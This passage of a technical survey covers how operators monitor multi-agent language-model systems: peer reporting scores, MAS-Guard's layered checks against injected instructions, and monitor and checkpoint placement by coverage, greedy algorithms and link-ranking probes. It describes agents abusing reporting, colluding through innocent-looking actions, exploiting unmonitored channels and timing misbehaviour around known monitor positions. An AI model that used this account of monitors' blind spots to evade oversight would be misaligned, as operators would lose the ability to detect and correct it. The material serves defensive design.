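Removing false reporters did worse than chance among the chatbots. It did best in several settings where the researchers prompted agents to abuse the reporting system, because those agents repeatedly revealed themselves. But an operator seldom knows in advance which kind of bad agent will appear. The score with escalating penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, and in 8 of them it needed less computing for checks than verifying every report did.

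The scheme depends on stable identities. An agent that could register again under a new name would reset its score to 2/3, and on a channel like OpenAI's message board, which did not verify senders' names, it could file reports as someone else. The verifier can also make mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt did not test attacks on the verifier, and they did not model groups of agents that coordinate their reports. The score also doesn't help with violations that nobody reports, so they suggest compulsory reviews, in which each agent periodically examines the actions of another agent chosen at random.

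### Agents that copy what they see

Peer monitoring requires agents to see one another's conduct, and this can change their behaviour even if no agent reports anything. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) studied this effect in 1,080 simulated episodes. In each episode, ten identical agents played one of six games for 20 rounds. By default, each agent knew only its own history and a summary of the group's last result. The researchers added between 10 and 90 observation links. Each link let one agent see another's past actions, so with 90 links every agent could observe all the others.

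| Game | Change in the group's result from no links to 90 |
|---|---|
| **Public goods:** contribute to a shared pool or keep the tokens | 41% lower |
| **Crowded bar:** go out or stay home, when going out pays only if fewer than 70% go | 35% lower |
| **Threshold project:** contribute to a project that pays only once it has enough | 23% lower |
| **Discovery:** try an unknown option whose value is the same for everyone | 11% higher |
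| **Number guessing:** make the group's guesses add up to a hidden number | Error 34% smaller |
| **Stag hunt:** choose a joint hunt that succeeds only if everyone joins | No significant trend |

Observation lowered the group's result in the three games that reward free-riding or crowding. In the public-goods game, agents that saw low contributions tended to lower their own. The decline was uneven in the threshold project, where the result had almost recovered at 70 links before falling to its lowest point at 90.

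The arrangement of the links mattered in the same three games. Ilami and Heydari compared four layouts with the same number of links. The worst layout, two tightly connected groups joined by a bridge, did 13% to 33% worse than the best. The researchers suspect that bad habits became established within each group, with too little outside information to correct them.

The agents couldn't punish or report each other, or even exchange messages, so the study tests the effect of visibility without enforcement. In Axelrod's norms game, by contrast, a defector who is seen can be punished. The agents also all ran on one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and other models may imitate each other less. Still, where agents gain by free-riding, an operator can take the simple precaution of giving a dedicated monitor the full record of actions and showing the working agents only a summary of the group's result. This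 is harder to combine with peer reporting, because agents need to see each other's actions to report them.

### Checks inside each agent

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combines checks inside each agent with a system-level layer. The inner checks look for malicious instructions hidden in users' messages or tool results, and test whether an action that changes something, such as sending an email, fits the user's request. For the system layer, the operator writes a charter for each agent that sets out its role, the content it may send and receive, and what it may do. Ordinary code checks the routes and formats of messages, and a language model checks whether their content fits the charter.

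Each check can allow an action, block it, send the agent feedback, or ask the user to confirm. If checks disagree, the strictest decision applies. In one test, an agent given a task about one student's quiz requested every student's records. The inner checks allowed the request, but the system layer blocked it because it went beyond the agent's charter.

Kachuee and colleagues also switched the layers on and off separately. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded against agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra:

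| Active checks | Malicious instructions that spread between agents | Attacks on single agents' tools and memory | All six sets of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 24.0% | 44.6% | 27.1% |
| **Inside agents only** | 23.8% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| **System layer only** | 11.1% | 38.9% | 22.0% |
| **Both** | 11.0% | 13.2% | 4.8% |

The inner checks barely reduced the success of instructions that spread from agent to agent, while the system layer cut it by more than half. The inner checks provided most of the protection against attacks on single agents. More than half of the test attacks were of this kind, so the inner checks look better in the overall figures. The first column of results matters more for an operator mainly concerned about harm passing between agents. Within the system layer, nearly all of the benefit came from judging content. Checking only routes, formats and permitted abilities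 reduced the overall success rate from 27.1% to 26.4%.

This arrangement needs access that operators don't always have. If another company's agent is reachable only through messages, the inner checks can't run inside it, and the system layer may detect a harmful action only after it has happened. Kachuee and colleagues also assume that the software connecting the agents is trustworthy and that messages can't bypass the checks. OpenAI's package repository would have been such a bypass. Writing the charters takes judgement, because loose ones let harmful actions through and strict ones block legitimate work. For the tests, a language model wrote the charters from each benchmark's documentation and sample tasks.

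Checks within each agent can also slow the work down. *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?* (Caldeira and Banerjee, 2025) compared control by a central coordinator, control within each agent and a hybrid of the two. Control within each agent made the agents' reasoning easier to follow, but extra checks and retries slowed the work. The central and hybrid designs produced answers of similar quality much more efficiently. However, the comparison only tested answering open-ended questions. The measures it names, such as helpfulness, transparency and running time, don't show which design would catch the most violations.

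### Should the whole community punish?

Once someone has detected a violation, the operator can leave punishment to specialised enforcers or to the whole community. Under community enforcement, ordinary agents punish a violator by withdrawing their cooperation, for example by ostracising it. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) analyses both approaches in one economic model. Enforcers in the model can punish violators directly, but they lose something by doing so, and they do it only if they expect to benefit from future cooperation.

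When specialised punishment is effective enough, the best arrangement in the model is for enforcers alone to punish an ordinary violator, and only once, while everyone else continues to cooperate. That continued cooperation gives enforcers a reason to punish. Suppose an enforcer loses 2 points by punishing a violator, but keeping cooperation going is worth 5 points to it. It will punish. If the community also responds to the violation by cooperating less, future cooperation may be worth only 1 point to the enforcer, and it will not punish.

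The community still has to penalise enforcers that neglect their duty. In the model, other agents do this by withdrawing cooperation. This answers the question, from Axelrod's work on metanorms, of who punishes those who fail to punish. When specialised punishment is weak, the community also has to punish ordinary violators.

These results assume that agents interact repeatedly, care about future gains and respond sensibly to incentives. Ye and Steinhardt warn that language-model agents may not fit these assumptions, since training and prompts can change their behaviour in unexpected ways. The model also assumes that enforcers need a reason to punish, but an operator can program an enforcer to act on every confirmed violation, whatever it gains from cooperation. Community punishment would then not weaken the enforcer's motivation, although it would still disrupt the work of innocent agents.

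## Placing monitors to observe as many agents or links as possible

Once an operator has decided who will monitor, it has to choose where to place the monitors. If the aim is to detect violations, this is a coverage problem. The operator has a limited number of monitors and must find the positions in the network from which they can observe the most agents or links.

The calculations in this section assume that a monitor attached to an agent reads everything the agent sends and receives. The monitor therefore observes all of the agent's links. It also observes the agent and its direct neighbours, as far as their conduct shows in those messages. Counting neighbours as observed is generous, because a monitor at agent A sees what its neighbour B writes to A but not what B writes to C.

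### Dominating sets, vertex covers and budgets

An operator that wants to observe every agent needs a **dominating set**, a set of monitored agents in which every other agent has at least one direct neighbour. An operator that wants to observe every link needs a **vertex cover**, a set of monitored agents that includes at least one end of every link. If the budget allows neither, the problem becomes **maximum coverage**, observing as many agents or links as possible with k monitors.

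In the twelve-agent network from the section on mapping, A and B have the most links. Monitors there observe only 7 of the 12 agents, because the monitor at A already observes every agent that the monitor at B does. Monitors at A and H observe 11 agents, missing only L. Yet each pair observes 10 of the 15 links. With monitors at A and B, the five unobserved links are all around H and K. With monitors at A and H, four of the five connect B to C, D, E and F.

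Observing every agent takes three monitors, for example at A, H and L. Agent C can be observed only from A, B or C, agent I only from H or I, and agent L only from K or L, so each of these agents needs its own monitor. Observing every link takes four monitors, at A, B, H and K, because the links A–C, B–D, G–H and K–L have no agents in common and each needs its own monitor. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2017) uses the term set packing for such a group, in which one detector can observe at most one member. Finding a set packing is a quick way to prove that a placement can't use fewer monitors.

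The best placement therefore depends on the objective. Once A has a monitor, adding one at B covers four more links but no more agents. An operator looking for agents that misbehave towards everyone they deal with doesn't need the second monitor. An operator worried about what two particular agents say to each other does need it, because without it B and C could exchange anything over their own link unmonitored, even though both count as observed.

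*AgentsNet* (2025), a set of coordination tests for language-model agents, includes a vertex-cover task because the chosen agents could serve as monitors that know of every interaction in the system. The agents exchange messages with their neighbours, and each then declares whether it is a coordinator. The score is the share of links with a coordinator on at least one end, reduced if some coordinators are unnecessary. On the twelve-agent network, choosing A, B, H and K would score 1. Adding G would lower the score to 0.8, because one of the five coordinators would be unnecessary.

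The task is to find a minimal cover, meaning one from which no agent can be dropped, but a minimal cover isn't always the smallest one. Monitors at A, C, D, E, F, H and K also observe every link, and removing any of these seven would leave a link unobserved, yet four monitors would be enough. An operator that starts with too many monitors and removes the unnecessary ones can get stuck with a cover like this.

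### Why exact answers become expensive

A computer can try all 66 ways to place two monitors among twelve agents. Ten monitors have about 17 trillion possible placements among 100 agents, and about 2.6 × 10²³ among 1,000. Some methods avoid checking every placement, but all three problems are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

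This is a statement about the hardest cases, and an operator's own network may be much easier. The search for the smallest dominating set can be written as an integer program. Let zᵢ be 1 if agent i gets a monitor and 0 if not:

minimise Σᵢ zᵢ, so that for every agent i, zᵢ + Σⱼ zⱼ ≥ 1, where j runs over i's neighbours

For L, the condition is z_L + z_K ≥ 1. A vertex cover instead needs one condition per link, zᵢ + zⱼ ≥ 1. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2023) solves a general version of this problem and notes that modern solvers can find the exact optimum for large networks despite the problem's theoretical difficulty. An operator with a few hundred agents and a stable map should probably try a solver first. Approximate methods make more sense when the map changes every few minutes or the solver doesn't finish in time.

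To observe every link, an operator can use a simple approximate method: pick any unobserved link, put monitors at both ends, and repeat until no unobserved link remains. The picked links never share an agent, so any placement that observes every link needs at least one monitor for each of them. This method uses two, so it never needs more than twice the minimum. On the twelve-agent network, picking A–B, G–H and K–L gives six monitors instead of the minimum of four.

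### The greedy algorithm

The greedy algorithm places monitors one at a time, always where the next one adds the most:

1. Start with no monitors.
2. For each remaining position, count the agents (or links) that a monitor there would observe and that no existing monitor observes.
3. Put a monitor at the position with the highest count.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the monitors run out or nothing remains unobserved.

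The table shows how many new agents each position would add on the twelve-agent network.

| Position | Round 1 | Round 2, after A | Round 3, after A and H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | chosen | chosen |
| **B** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **C, D, E, F (each)** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **G** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **H** | 5 | 4 | chosen |
| **I, J (each)** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **K** | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **L** | 2 | 2 | 1 |

K and L tie in the third round. The algorithm's guarantee holds however it breaks ties, according to *Optimization of submodular functions*, a set of university notes. The choice can still matter to the operator, because a monitor at K sees L's messages only when they go to K, while a monitor at L sees everything L sends, including messages on links that the map may have missed.

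When the algorithm counts links instead of agents, it again starts with A, which has six links. B and H would then add four each, so it picks them in the next two rounds, in either order, bringing the total to 14 of 15 links. Choosing K or L in the fourth round adds the last link.

Choosing ten monitors among 1,000 agents takes about 10,000 of these counts, but a shortcut often reduces the number. The amount a position adds never grows as other monitors join, so its old count is an upper limit on its new one. After choosing A, the algorithm recounts B, which had the next-highest count, and finds that it has dropped from 6 to 0. It then recounts H, which has dropped from 5 to 4. No other position's old count exceeds 3, so the algorithm chooses H after two recounts instead of eleven.

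Leskovec and colleagues used this shortcut in CELF (Cost-Effective Lazy Forward), a method in their 2007 paper on detecting outbreaks in networks. *Social Sensor Placement in Large Scale Networks* (2013), a paper on choosing good observation points among the users of a social network, warns that in the worst case CELF needs as many counts as the plain version.

### Why greedy achieves at least 63% of the best coverage

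The greedy algorithm never revises a choice, so it can miss the best placement. Suppose P and Q each lead a team of five workers. R, one of P's workers, also exchanges messages with two of its teammates and three of Q's workers. A monitor at R observes seven agents, while one at P or Q observes six. The greedy algorithm picks R, then Q, and observes 10 of the 12 agents. Monitors at P and Q would observe all 12.

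There is a limit to how badly this can go. *Social Sensor Placement in Large Scale Networks* credits the result to a 1978 paper by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher and gives two conditions for it. Adding a monitor must never reduce the total, and the total must be submodular, the mathematical term for diminishing returns. If F(S) is what a set of monitors S observes, and T contains all of S and possibly more, then for any further monitor s:

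F(S with s) − F(S) ≥ F(T with s) − F(T)

Coverage meets this condition because different monitors can observe the same agents. In the example network, a monitor on H adds five agents to coverage if it is the only monitor, but only four if A already has one, because both monitors can observe G. Placing more monitors elsewhere can't increase the number of agents that a monitor on H adds.

The argument for the limit is short. Suppose the best k monitors observe M agents, and greedy has observed c so far. Adding all of the best k monitors would bring the total to at least M, so together they would add at least M − c. By diminishing returns, their separate contributions sum to at least that much, and so at least one of them would add (M − c)/k or more. Greedy's next choice adds at least as much as that one. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k steps:

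greedy's coverage ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] × M

This is 75% of the best possible coverage for two monitors, 67% for five and 65% for ten. As k grows, it falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the team example, the greedy algorithm achieved 83%.

The guarantee is relative to the best placement, which may observe little of the network. If the best placement of ten monitors would observe 40% of a large network, the greedy algorithm's placement is guaranteed to observe at least about 26%.

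Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, showed that more computation can give a better guarantee. Their method tries every set of q starting positions and completes each one greedily. With five monitors, trying each position as the sole starting point (q = 1) raises the guarantee from 67% to 75%, but takes roughly n times as much computation in a network of n agents. In the team example, this would find P and Q. They also proved that no algorithm limited to the same order of computation can guarantee more. For coverage specifically, Ben-Ameur, Chahed and Nematollahi (2026), in *Stochastic Multi-Robot Monitoring on Graphs under Markovian Mobility*, note that no polynomial-time method can guarantee better than 1 − 1/e in general, unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

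A different guarantee applies when the operator keeps adding monitors until it observes everything. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026), which chooses measuring locations greedily, gives both results. For complete coverage, greedy placement needs at most H(d) times the minimum number of monitors, where d is the most that any single monitor observes and H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d. In the twelve-agent network, d is 7 and H(d) is about 2.6, so greedy placement could in principle need seven monitors instead of three, but in practice it finds a solution with three.

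*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) proves that correctors also have diminishing returns in a mathematical model of language-model agents that share beliefs, so the greedy algorithm's guarantee applies to placing correctors in that model.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee fails when monitors are worth more together than separately. Suppose I and L are colluding, and the operator can recognise the plan only by observing both. No single position observes both, so every first choice scores zero and the greedy method has no basis for choosing among them. Monitors at H and K would together catch the collusion. The colluding coding agents in Hagag and colleagues' work pose this kind of problem, since each of their actions looked harmless alone. An operator that suspects particular pairs can count each pair as one item, observed only when both agents are,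 and compare whole sets of positions instead of adding one at a time.

Worst-case aims cause a similar problem. An operator might want to maximise the chance of detecting a violation by the agent least likely to be caught. That chance stays at zero until every agent has some monitor that might see it, so early choices again all score the same. Ben-Ameur and colleagues found that diminishing returns can fail to hold for this aim even when monitors move around the network, if each monitor follows its own pattern.

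False alarms can break the other condition, because a monitor that catches few violations and interrupts a lot of legitimate work can lower the total value of a placement. The greedy algorithm can stop when no remaining position adds value, but the 63% guarantee no longer applies.

The greedy algorithm needs a change when monitors differ in cost. Suppose the budget is 10, a monitor at A costs 10 because A handles so much traffic, and monitors at B and H cost 5 each. The plain greedy algorithm picks A, which uses the whole budget and observes 7 agents, while B and H together would observe 11. Choosing by agents observed per unit of cost selects B and H. But this rule can also fail, because a very cheap monitor that observes almost nothing may be chosen first and leave too little money for a good one. An operator can run both versions and keep the placement that observes more agents.

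Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the network as mapped. OpenAI's intended network had no links between agents, so the greedy algorithm could have placed monitors perfectly on it and still missed the message board.

### Agents that avoid the monitors

So far, the violations have not depended on where the monitors are, but an agent that knows the placement can misbehave where no monitor observes it. With a single monitor fixed at A, the five agents from H to L can be sure that it isn't observing them.

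*Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* treats monitor placement as a game between a defender with a limited number of detectors and an attacker that spreads its attacks over the network. The defender usually does best by making the detectors' positions unpredictable. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* extends the game to sensors of different quality and builds a randomised inspection plan from a minimum set cover, the smallest set of positions from which sensors can observe the whole network.

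The same approach works on the twelve-agent network. If the operator moves its one monitor at random among A, H and L, spending a third of the time at each, every agent is observed at least a third of the time. No other schedule can guarantee more. The monitor can see at most one of C, I and L at once, so the operator catches a violator that picks at random among those three at most a third of the time. The moving monitor observes about 4.7 agents on average, while one fixed at A observes 7. Moving the monitor is therefore worthwhile only if agents can learn its position and react to it.

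With several monitors, the operator can also coordinate their movements. Two monitors that never choose the same position among A, H and L observe every agent at least 67% of the time. If they move independently, this falls to 56%, because they sometimes choose the same place. Ben-Ameur and colleagues proved that when r monitors independently follow the best common pattern, they achieve at least 1 − (1 − 1/r)ʳ of what perfect coordination could, both on average and for the least-observed agent. Greedy's guarantee has the same formula, which gives 75% for two monitors and never less than 63%. When monitors move independently, an agent that learns one monitor's position also learns nothing about the others.

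### Adding weights for harm, likelihood, delay and error

Counting agents treats them all as equally dangerous. A more useful objective estimates how much harm the monitors prevent:

F(S) = Σᵢ pᵢ hᵢ rᵢ [1 − (1 − q)^mᵢ]

For each agent i, pᵢ is the probability that it commits a violation in a given week, and hᵢ is the harm if nobody intervenes. The share of that harm that can still be prevented when a monitor notices is rᵢ, which falls as detection takes longer. Of the monitors in S, mᵢ can see the agent, and each of these recognises a violation with probability q. The formula assumes that monitors err independently. It still has diminishing returns as monitors are added, so the greedy algorithm keeps its guarantee.

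Suppose every agent has a 10% chance of a violation per week. A violation by any agent except L causes 10 units of harm, all preventable. L makes payments, so a violation there causes 200 units of harm, but only half is preventable because the rest of the money is gone before anyone can react. L then counts for 0.1 × 200 × 0.5 = 10, and every other agent counts for 0.1 × 10 × 1 = 1. Let q be 0.8, slightly below the share of attacks that Gosmar and Dahl's listener caught with Gemma.

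| Monitors | Agents observed | Expected harm prevented per week |
|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 7 | 6.6 |
| **A and H** | 11 | 9.0 |
| **A and K** | 10 | 15.2 |

The greedy algorithm now picks K, which observes L, and then A. This pair observes one fewer agent than A and H but prevents much more harm.

The best place for a third monitor depends on how accurate the monitors are. A monitor at H would be the first to observe I and J and the second to observe G, H and K, preventing another 2.1 units. A monitor at L would be the second to observe K and L, preventing 1.8. But if monitors recognise only 60% of violations, the one at H would prevent 1.9 and the one at L 2.6. When monitors are less reliable, adding a second observer for a dangerous agent can prevent more than adding a first observer for two ordinary agents.

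This advantage disappears if both monitors miss the same things, as two copies of one model with the same instructions may. An operator that puts two monitors on one agent should therefore use different models or different kinds of check. The estimates of pᵢ and hᵢ will often be rough, so it also makes sense to vary them and see whether the chosen positions change. In this example, A and K remain the best pair as long as L counts as much as about 2 to 34 ordinary agents.

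### How close do simple centrality rules come?

An operator could put monitors at the agents with the highest centrality scores instead of running an optimisation. In *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems*, Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira (2026) measured how much protection an operator loses by taking this shortcut. They studied control systems, such as power grids, in which many connected subsystems adjust to one another.

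In the main model, each subsystem has a single value and continually moves it towards its neighbours' values. An attacker feeds false data into one or two subsystems, and the disturbance spreads through the links. The defender can monitor only one subsystem and raises an alarm if the disturbance there, averaged over time, exceeds a fixed threshold. The attacker has limited energy and wants to stay below the threshold.

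Nguyen and colleagues scored each monitor position by its worst-case attack impact, the largest disturbance, summed over all subsystems, that an attacker can cause without setting off the alarm. The defender doesn't know which subsystems the attacker will choose, so the best position is the one that minimizes this impact. The measure differs from coverage because a monitor can detect a distant attack if enough of the disturbance reaches it.

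The researchers generated 30 random networks for each even number of subsystems from 10 to 20, linking each pair of subsystems with a probability of 50%. They compared the best position with those that had the highest degree, the highest closeness and the highest betweenness. A combined rule calculated the worst case for each of these three choices and kept the one whose worst case was best.

Betweenness was the best single measure. In networks of 10 to 14 subsystems, choosing positions by betweenness gave a worst-case impact within 10% of the optimum in at least three quarters of cases. The combined rule did as well or better, and against attacks on two subsystems it found an optimal position in at least three quarters of the networks. With 16 to 20 subsystems, the gaps from the optimum stayed under 15% for both betweenness and the combined rule, while degree and closeness fell further behind.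 Choosing by a single measure took about 90% less computing time than finding the optimum, and the combined rule took about 70% less.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried a standard test model of a power grid with 14 junctions. Junction 4 scored highest on all the centrality measures, but the best position was junction 2. A monitor at junction 4 allowed less than 2% more damage than one at junction 2, while a monitor at junction 8 allowed 10% more.

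These results support betweenness as a quick rule for placing one monitor in a small, densely connected network. The paper's abstract recommends the approach for large networks, but its largest test had 20 subsystems. In addition, every test used a single monitor, so the problem of overlap never arose. Applying each rule to the twelve-agent network shows how much overlap can matter:

| Rule | First two positions | Agents observed | Third position | Agents observed by all three | Links observed by all three |
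|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Degree** | A, B | 7 | H | 11 | 14 |
| **Closeness** | A, G | 8 | H | 11 | 10 |
| **Betweenness** | A, H | 11 | G | 11 | 10 |
| **Eigenvector** | A, B | 7 | One of C to F | 7 | 10 |
| **Greedy, counting agents** | A, H | 11 | L | 12 | 11 |
| **Greedy, counting links** | A, B | 7 | H | 11 | 14 |

Betweenness finds the best two positions for observing agents. Its third choice, G, adds nothing because A and H already observe G and all its neighbors. Degree does poorly at observing agents when there are two monitors, but it matches greedy at observing links. Each agent's degree is the number of links a monitor there would observe, and two monitors duplicate at most the one link between them. An operator that wants a quick rule can therefore use degree for links, but for agents it needs to subtract those that existing monitors already observe, as greedy does.

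## Choosing checkpoints in language-model agent workflows

In a workflow of language-model agents, a checkpoint is a place where a monitor or corrector inspects work before it moves on. Checking a message usually requires another model call, which costs money and takes time, and a false alarm can spoil work that was going well. The operator therefore wants checkpoints only where an error would change the result.

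Coverage alone doesn't identify where to place monitors, because two links can look identical on a map of the network even though errors on one are more harmful. Suppose a customer-service team handles refunds. A database agent looks up the purchase date, a policy agent looks up the return period, and a supervisor agent decides. If the database agent reports the wrong date, the other agents can't detect the error because they don't have the order. If the policy agent misquotes a rule that is also in the supervisor's instructions, the error may do no harm.

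### How the layout changes the damage from one faulty agent

Early work on this problem compared whole layouts. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing teams of agents, two for each of three layouts. Linear teams pass work one way along a chain. In flat teams, all agents talk to each other. Hierarchical teams add a higher-level agent, such as a judge, above agents that discuss the task. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and did coding, arithmetic, translation and judging the quality of texts.

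Huang and colleagues made one agent in each team faulty. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made inconspicuous mistakes, or intercepted its messages and corrupted a fifth of the lines or sentences. On a scale from 0 to 100, average scores fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear teams. They attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can discard a bad one.

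Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks. Both hierarchical teams did all four tasks, but one of the linear teams and one of the flat teams did only the coding task, where faults lowered scores by 22.6 points on average, compared with 4.7 in translation.

*MESA* tested layouts of five or six agents in 2026 by corrupting one link at a time. In a customer-service task, this turned a correct decision into a wrong one about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a mesh, where every agent can message every other. The result confirms that chains are fragile, but the mesh did best here, while flat teams came second in the earlier study. One likely reason for the difference is that one of those flat teams had only two agents and the other had two to five, so a faulty agent's partner often had nobody else to compare it with.

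The information agents share also matters. In *MESA*'s debate task, every agent received the full question, and no layout averaged more than about 7%.

Huang and colleagues also found that the faulty agent's role mattered. In most of their tests, the faulty agent did the work itself. When they instead corrupted the agent that gives the instructions, the coding score fell from 29.3 to 25.3 in one team and from 26.8 to 22.0 in another. The differences are small, but they suggest checking instructions before other agents act on them.

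Their remedy was to check everything. An extra agent, the Inspector, read every message and corrected the errors it found. The researchers also tried telling each agent in its instructions to challenge what it received. In a three-agent coding team, one agent with rewritten instructions had lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3:

| Remedy | Score | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 43.3 | 0% |
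| **Agents challenge each other** | 70.7 | 83% |
| **Inspector reads every message** | 74.4 | 95% |
| **Both** | 75.0 | 96% |

An operator should probably try the instructions to challenge first, since they recovered most of the loss without an extra agent. Ordinary software can also replace some model calls. Syntax errors barely affected the same coding team, which ran its programs through a compiler. Errors of meaning, such as a loop that starts at the wrong number, did more damage in most teams, so those are the errors worth paying a model to check for.

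### Ranking links by probing normal runs

For an operator that can't afford to inspect every message, *MESA* ranks the links by how much damage false information would do if it entered there. The method needs a map of the workflow and a set of sample tasks with known correct answers. It needs no records of past attacks. The score combines eight features:

| Feature of a link | What it measures | Effect on the score |
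|---|---|---|
| **Betweenness** | Share of shortest paths that use the link | Raises it |
| **Bottleneck** | Length of the shortest route around the link | Raises it |
| **Bridge** | Whether the link is the only route | Raises it |
| **Endpoint degree** | Number of links of the better-connected agent at its ends | Lowers it |
| **Sender's out-degree** | Number of agents the sender writes to | Lowers it |
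| **Receiver's in-degree** | Number of agents the receiver reads | Lowers it |
| **Removal probe** | Accuracy lost when the link is cut | Raises it |
| **Masking probe** | Accuracy lost when uninformative text replaces the link's messages | Raises it |

The three degree features lower the score because well-connected agents have more chances to compare what they are told. In the twelve-agent network, the link between A and B joins the two agents with the most links, yet it would rank low on graph features. It is on the shortest paths between only 7 of the 66 pairs of agents, while the link between G and H is on those between 35 pairs, and those pairs have no other route.

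The two probes test whether the team uses the link. Cutting a link shows whether the workflow depends on the channel at all. Masking keeps the channel open, so any loss of accuracy comes from the missing information. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the sample tasks normally and record the accuracy.
2. For each link, run the tasks again with the link cut, and once more with its messages masked.
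3. Rank the links on each feature from 0 to 1, where 1 means the greatest risk. The bridge feature is simply 1 or 0.
4. Average the eight values.

For a link e, with r_f(e) as its value on feature f:

score(e) = (1/8) Σ_f r_f(e)

Suppose the database agent's link to the supervisor isn't a bridge, gets 0.6 on each of the other five graph features, and ranks top on both probes. Its overall score is (0 + 5 × 0.6 + 2) / 8 = 0.63. Another link is a bridge, ranks top on betweenness and bottleneck, and gets 0.5 on each of the three degree features, but the team ignores its messages, so it gets 0 on both probes. Its overall score is (3 + 1.5 + 0) / 8 = 0.56. Although the probes have only a quarter of the weight, they can still put a link the team relies on ahead of one that only looks important in the graph. They affect the ranking more in a ring or a chain, where links tie on several graph features.

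The researchers tested and rejected three other features. One was the distance from the receiving agent to the final decision. When they added it, the share of harmful interventions that the ranking captured fell by 4.4 percentage points, so the results don't support a general rule of checking close to the end. Weights learned from records of successful attacks did no better than equal weights on new layouts and models.

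To test the ranking, they replaced the messages on one link at a time with relevant but false information. An intervention succeeded if a task that the team had solved correctly now came out wrong. The probes and the interventions used different tasks. The table shows the share of successful interventions in customer service that entered through the selected links:

| How the links were selected | 10% of links | 20% of links |
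|---|---|---|
| **Random choice** | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| **Graph features alone** | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| **Graph features and probes** | 33.9% | 42.9% |

The best possible ranking, which uses the actual outcomes of the interventions, captured 39.6% with 10% of links. The probes supplied nearly all of the improvement over random choice. The workflows had only 4 to 14 links, and the method rounds the budget up, so "10% of links" means one or two links. This is also why random choice captured more than 10%.

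Capturing an intervention here means only that it entered through a selected link. To measure how many a monitor would stop, the researchers attached a detector that compares each message with the receiver's evidence from other sources. Each flagged message was replaced with a neutral placeholder, and the agents redid the remaining work.

| Links monitored | Interventions prevented | Normal performance kept | Detector calls |
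|---|---|---|---|
| **20%, random** | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| **20%, top-ranked** | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| **40%, top-ranked** | 33.1% | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| **All** | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Monitoring the top-ranked 20% of links stopped almost as many interventions as monitoring all links, with less than a quarter of the detector calls. But even full monitoring stopped only about a third of the interventions, so beyond 20% of links an operator would gain more from a better detector than from more checkpoints. The test covered ten combinations of model and layout, and the margins of error are wide, from 21% to 44% for the top-ranked links and from 0% to 29% for random ones.

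The detector wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless messages wherever it was placed. These false alarms hurt the team's performance more on the top-ranked links, because the team needs the messages sent there. The operator should put its most accurate detector on these links, even if a cheaper one is good enough elsewhere.

The ranking captured only 1.2 percentage points more than random choice in a software-engineering team whose agents all had the same specification. In two randomly generated networks with many alternative routes, the scores had little relation to the damage. The method also ranks only messages between agents, so tool results and shared memory need their own checks.

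### Choosing stages that tell faults apart

A monitor can also help an operator find where a failure began. The best positions for this may differ from those that prevent the most damage, because an operator can't tell faults apart using two monitors that react to every fault in the same way. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that engineers use to decide which stations on a production line need sensors.

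Their method takes logs of completed runs and doesn't rerun the system. The operator groups the log into stages, such as retrieving facts, reasoning and writing the answer. It then turns each stage's input and output into a short list of numbers. For tool use these can be counts, such as the number of failed calls, while for text they come from a language encoder. Fault-free runs show how each stage normally depends on earlier ones. For stage k:

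xₖ = F xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ + H zₖ + noise

yₖ = C xₖ + noise

Here uₖ is the information supplied to the stage, xₖ is its hidden condition and yₖ is what a monitor can measure. A fault zₖ enters through H, and F determines how much of it reaches the next stage. At a later stage l, the fault changes the measurement by:

C F^(l−k) H zₖ

This pattern is the fault's signature. The formula applies when all stages have the same F, and the general version multiplies together a separate F for each stage.

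The operator then chooses a set S of at most b stages to monitor, so as to maximise:

log det(Σ Iₗ + ηI), summed over the stages l in S

Iₗ is a table of how strongly stage l responds to each possible fault, relative to normal variation, and how much the responses to different faults overlap. The determinant, det, is large when the chosen stages respond strongly to every fault and differently to each one. The tiny constant η only keeps the logarithm defined when the determinant would otherwise be zero.

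Suppose a retrieval error or a reasoning error can each change a team's outputs by one unit:

| Output | Response to a retrieval error | Response to a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| **Search result** | 1 | 0 |
| **Draft** | 1 | 1 |
| **Final answer** | 1 | 1 |

If the operator monitors the draft and the final answer, the squared responses add up to 2 for each fault, and the overlap (the sum of the products) is also 2. Without η, the determinant is 2 × 2 − 2² = 0. Both monitors detect that something is wrong, but neither helps to identify the fault. If the operator monitors the search result and the final answer instead, the squared responses add up to 2 for the retrieval fault and 1 for the reasoning fault, and the overlap is 1, so the determinant is 2 × 1 − 1² = 1. A fault that appears in both outputs began in retrieval, and one that appears only in the final answer began in reasoning.

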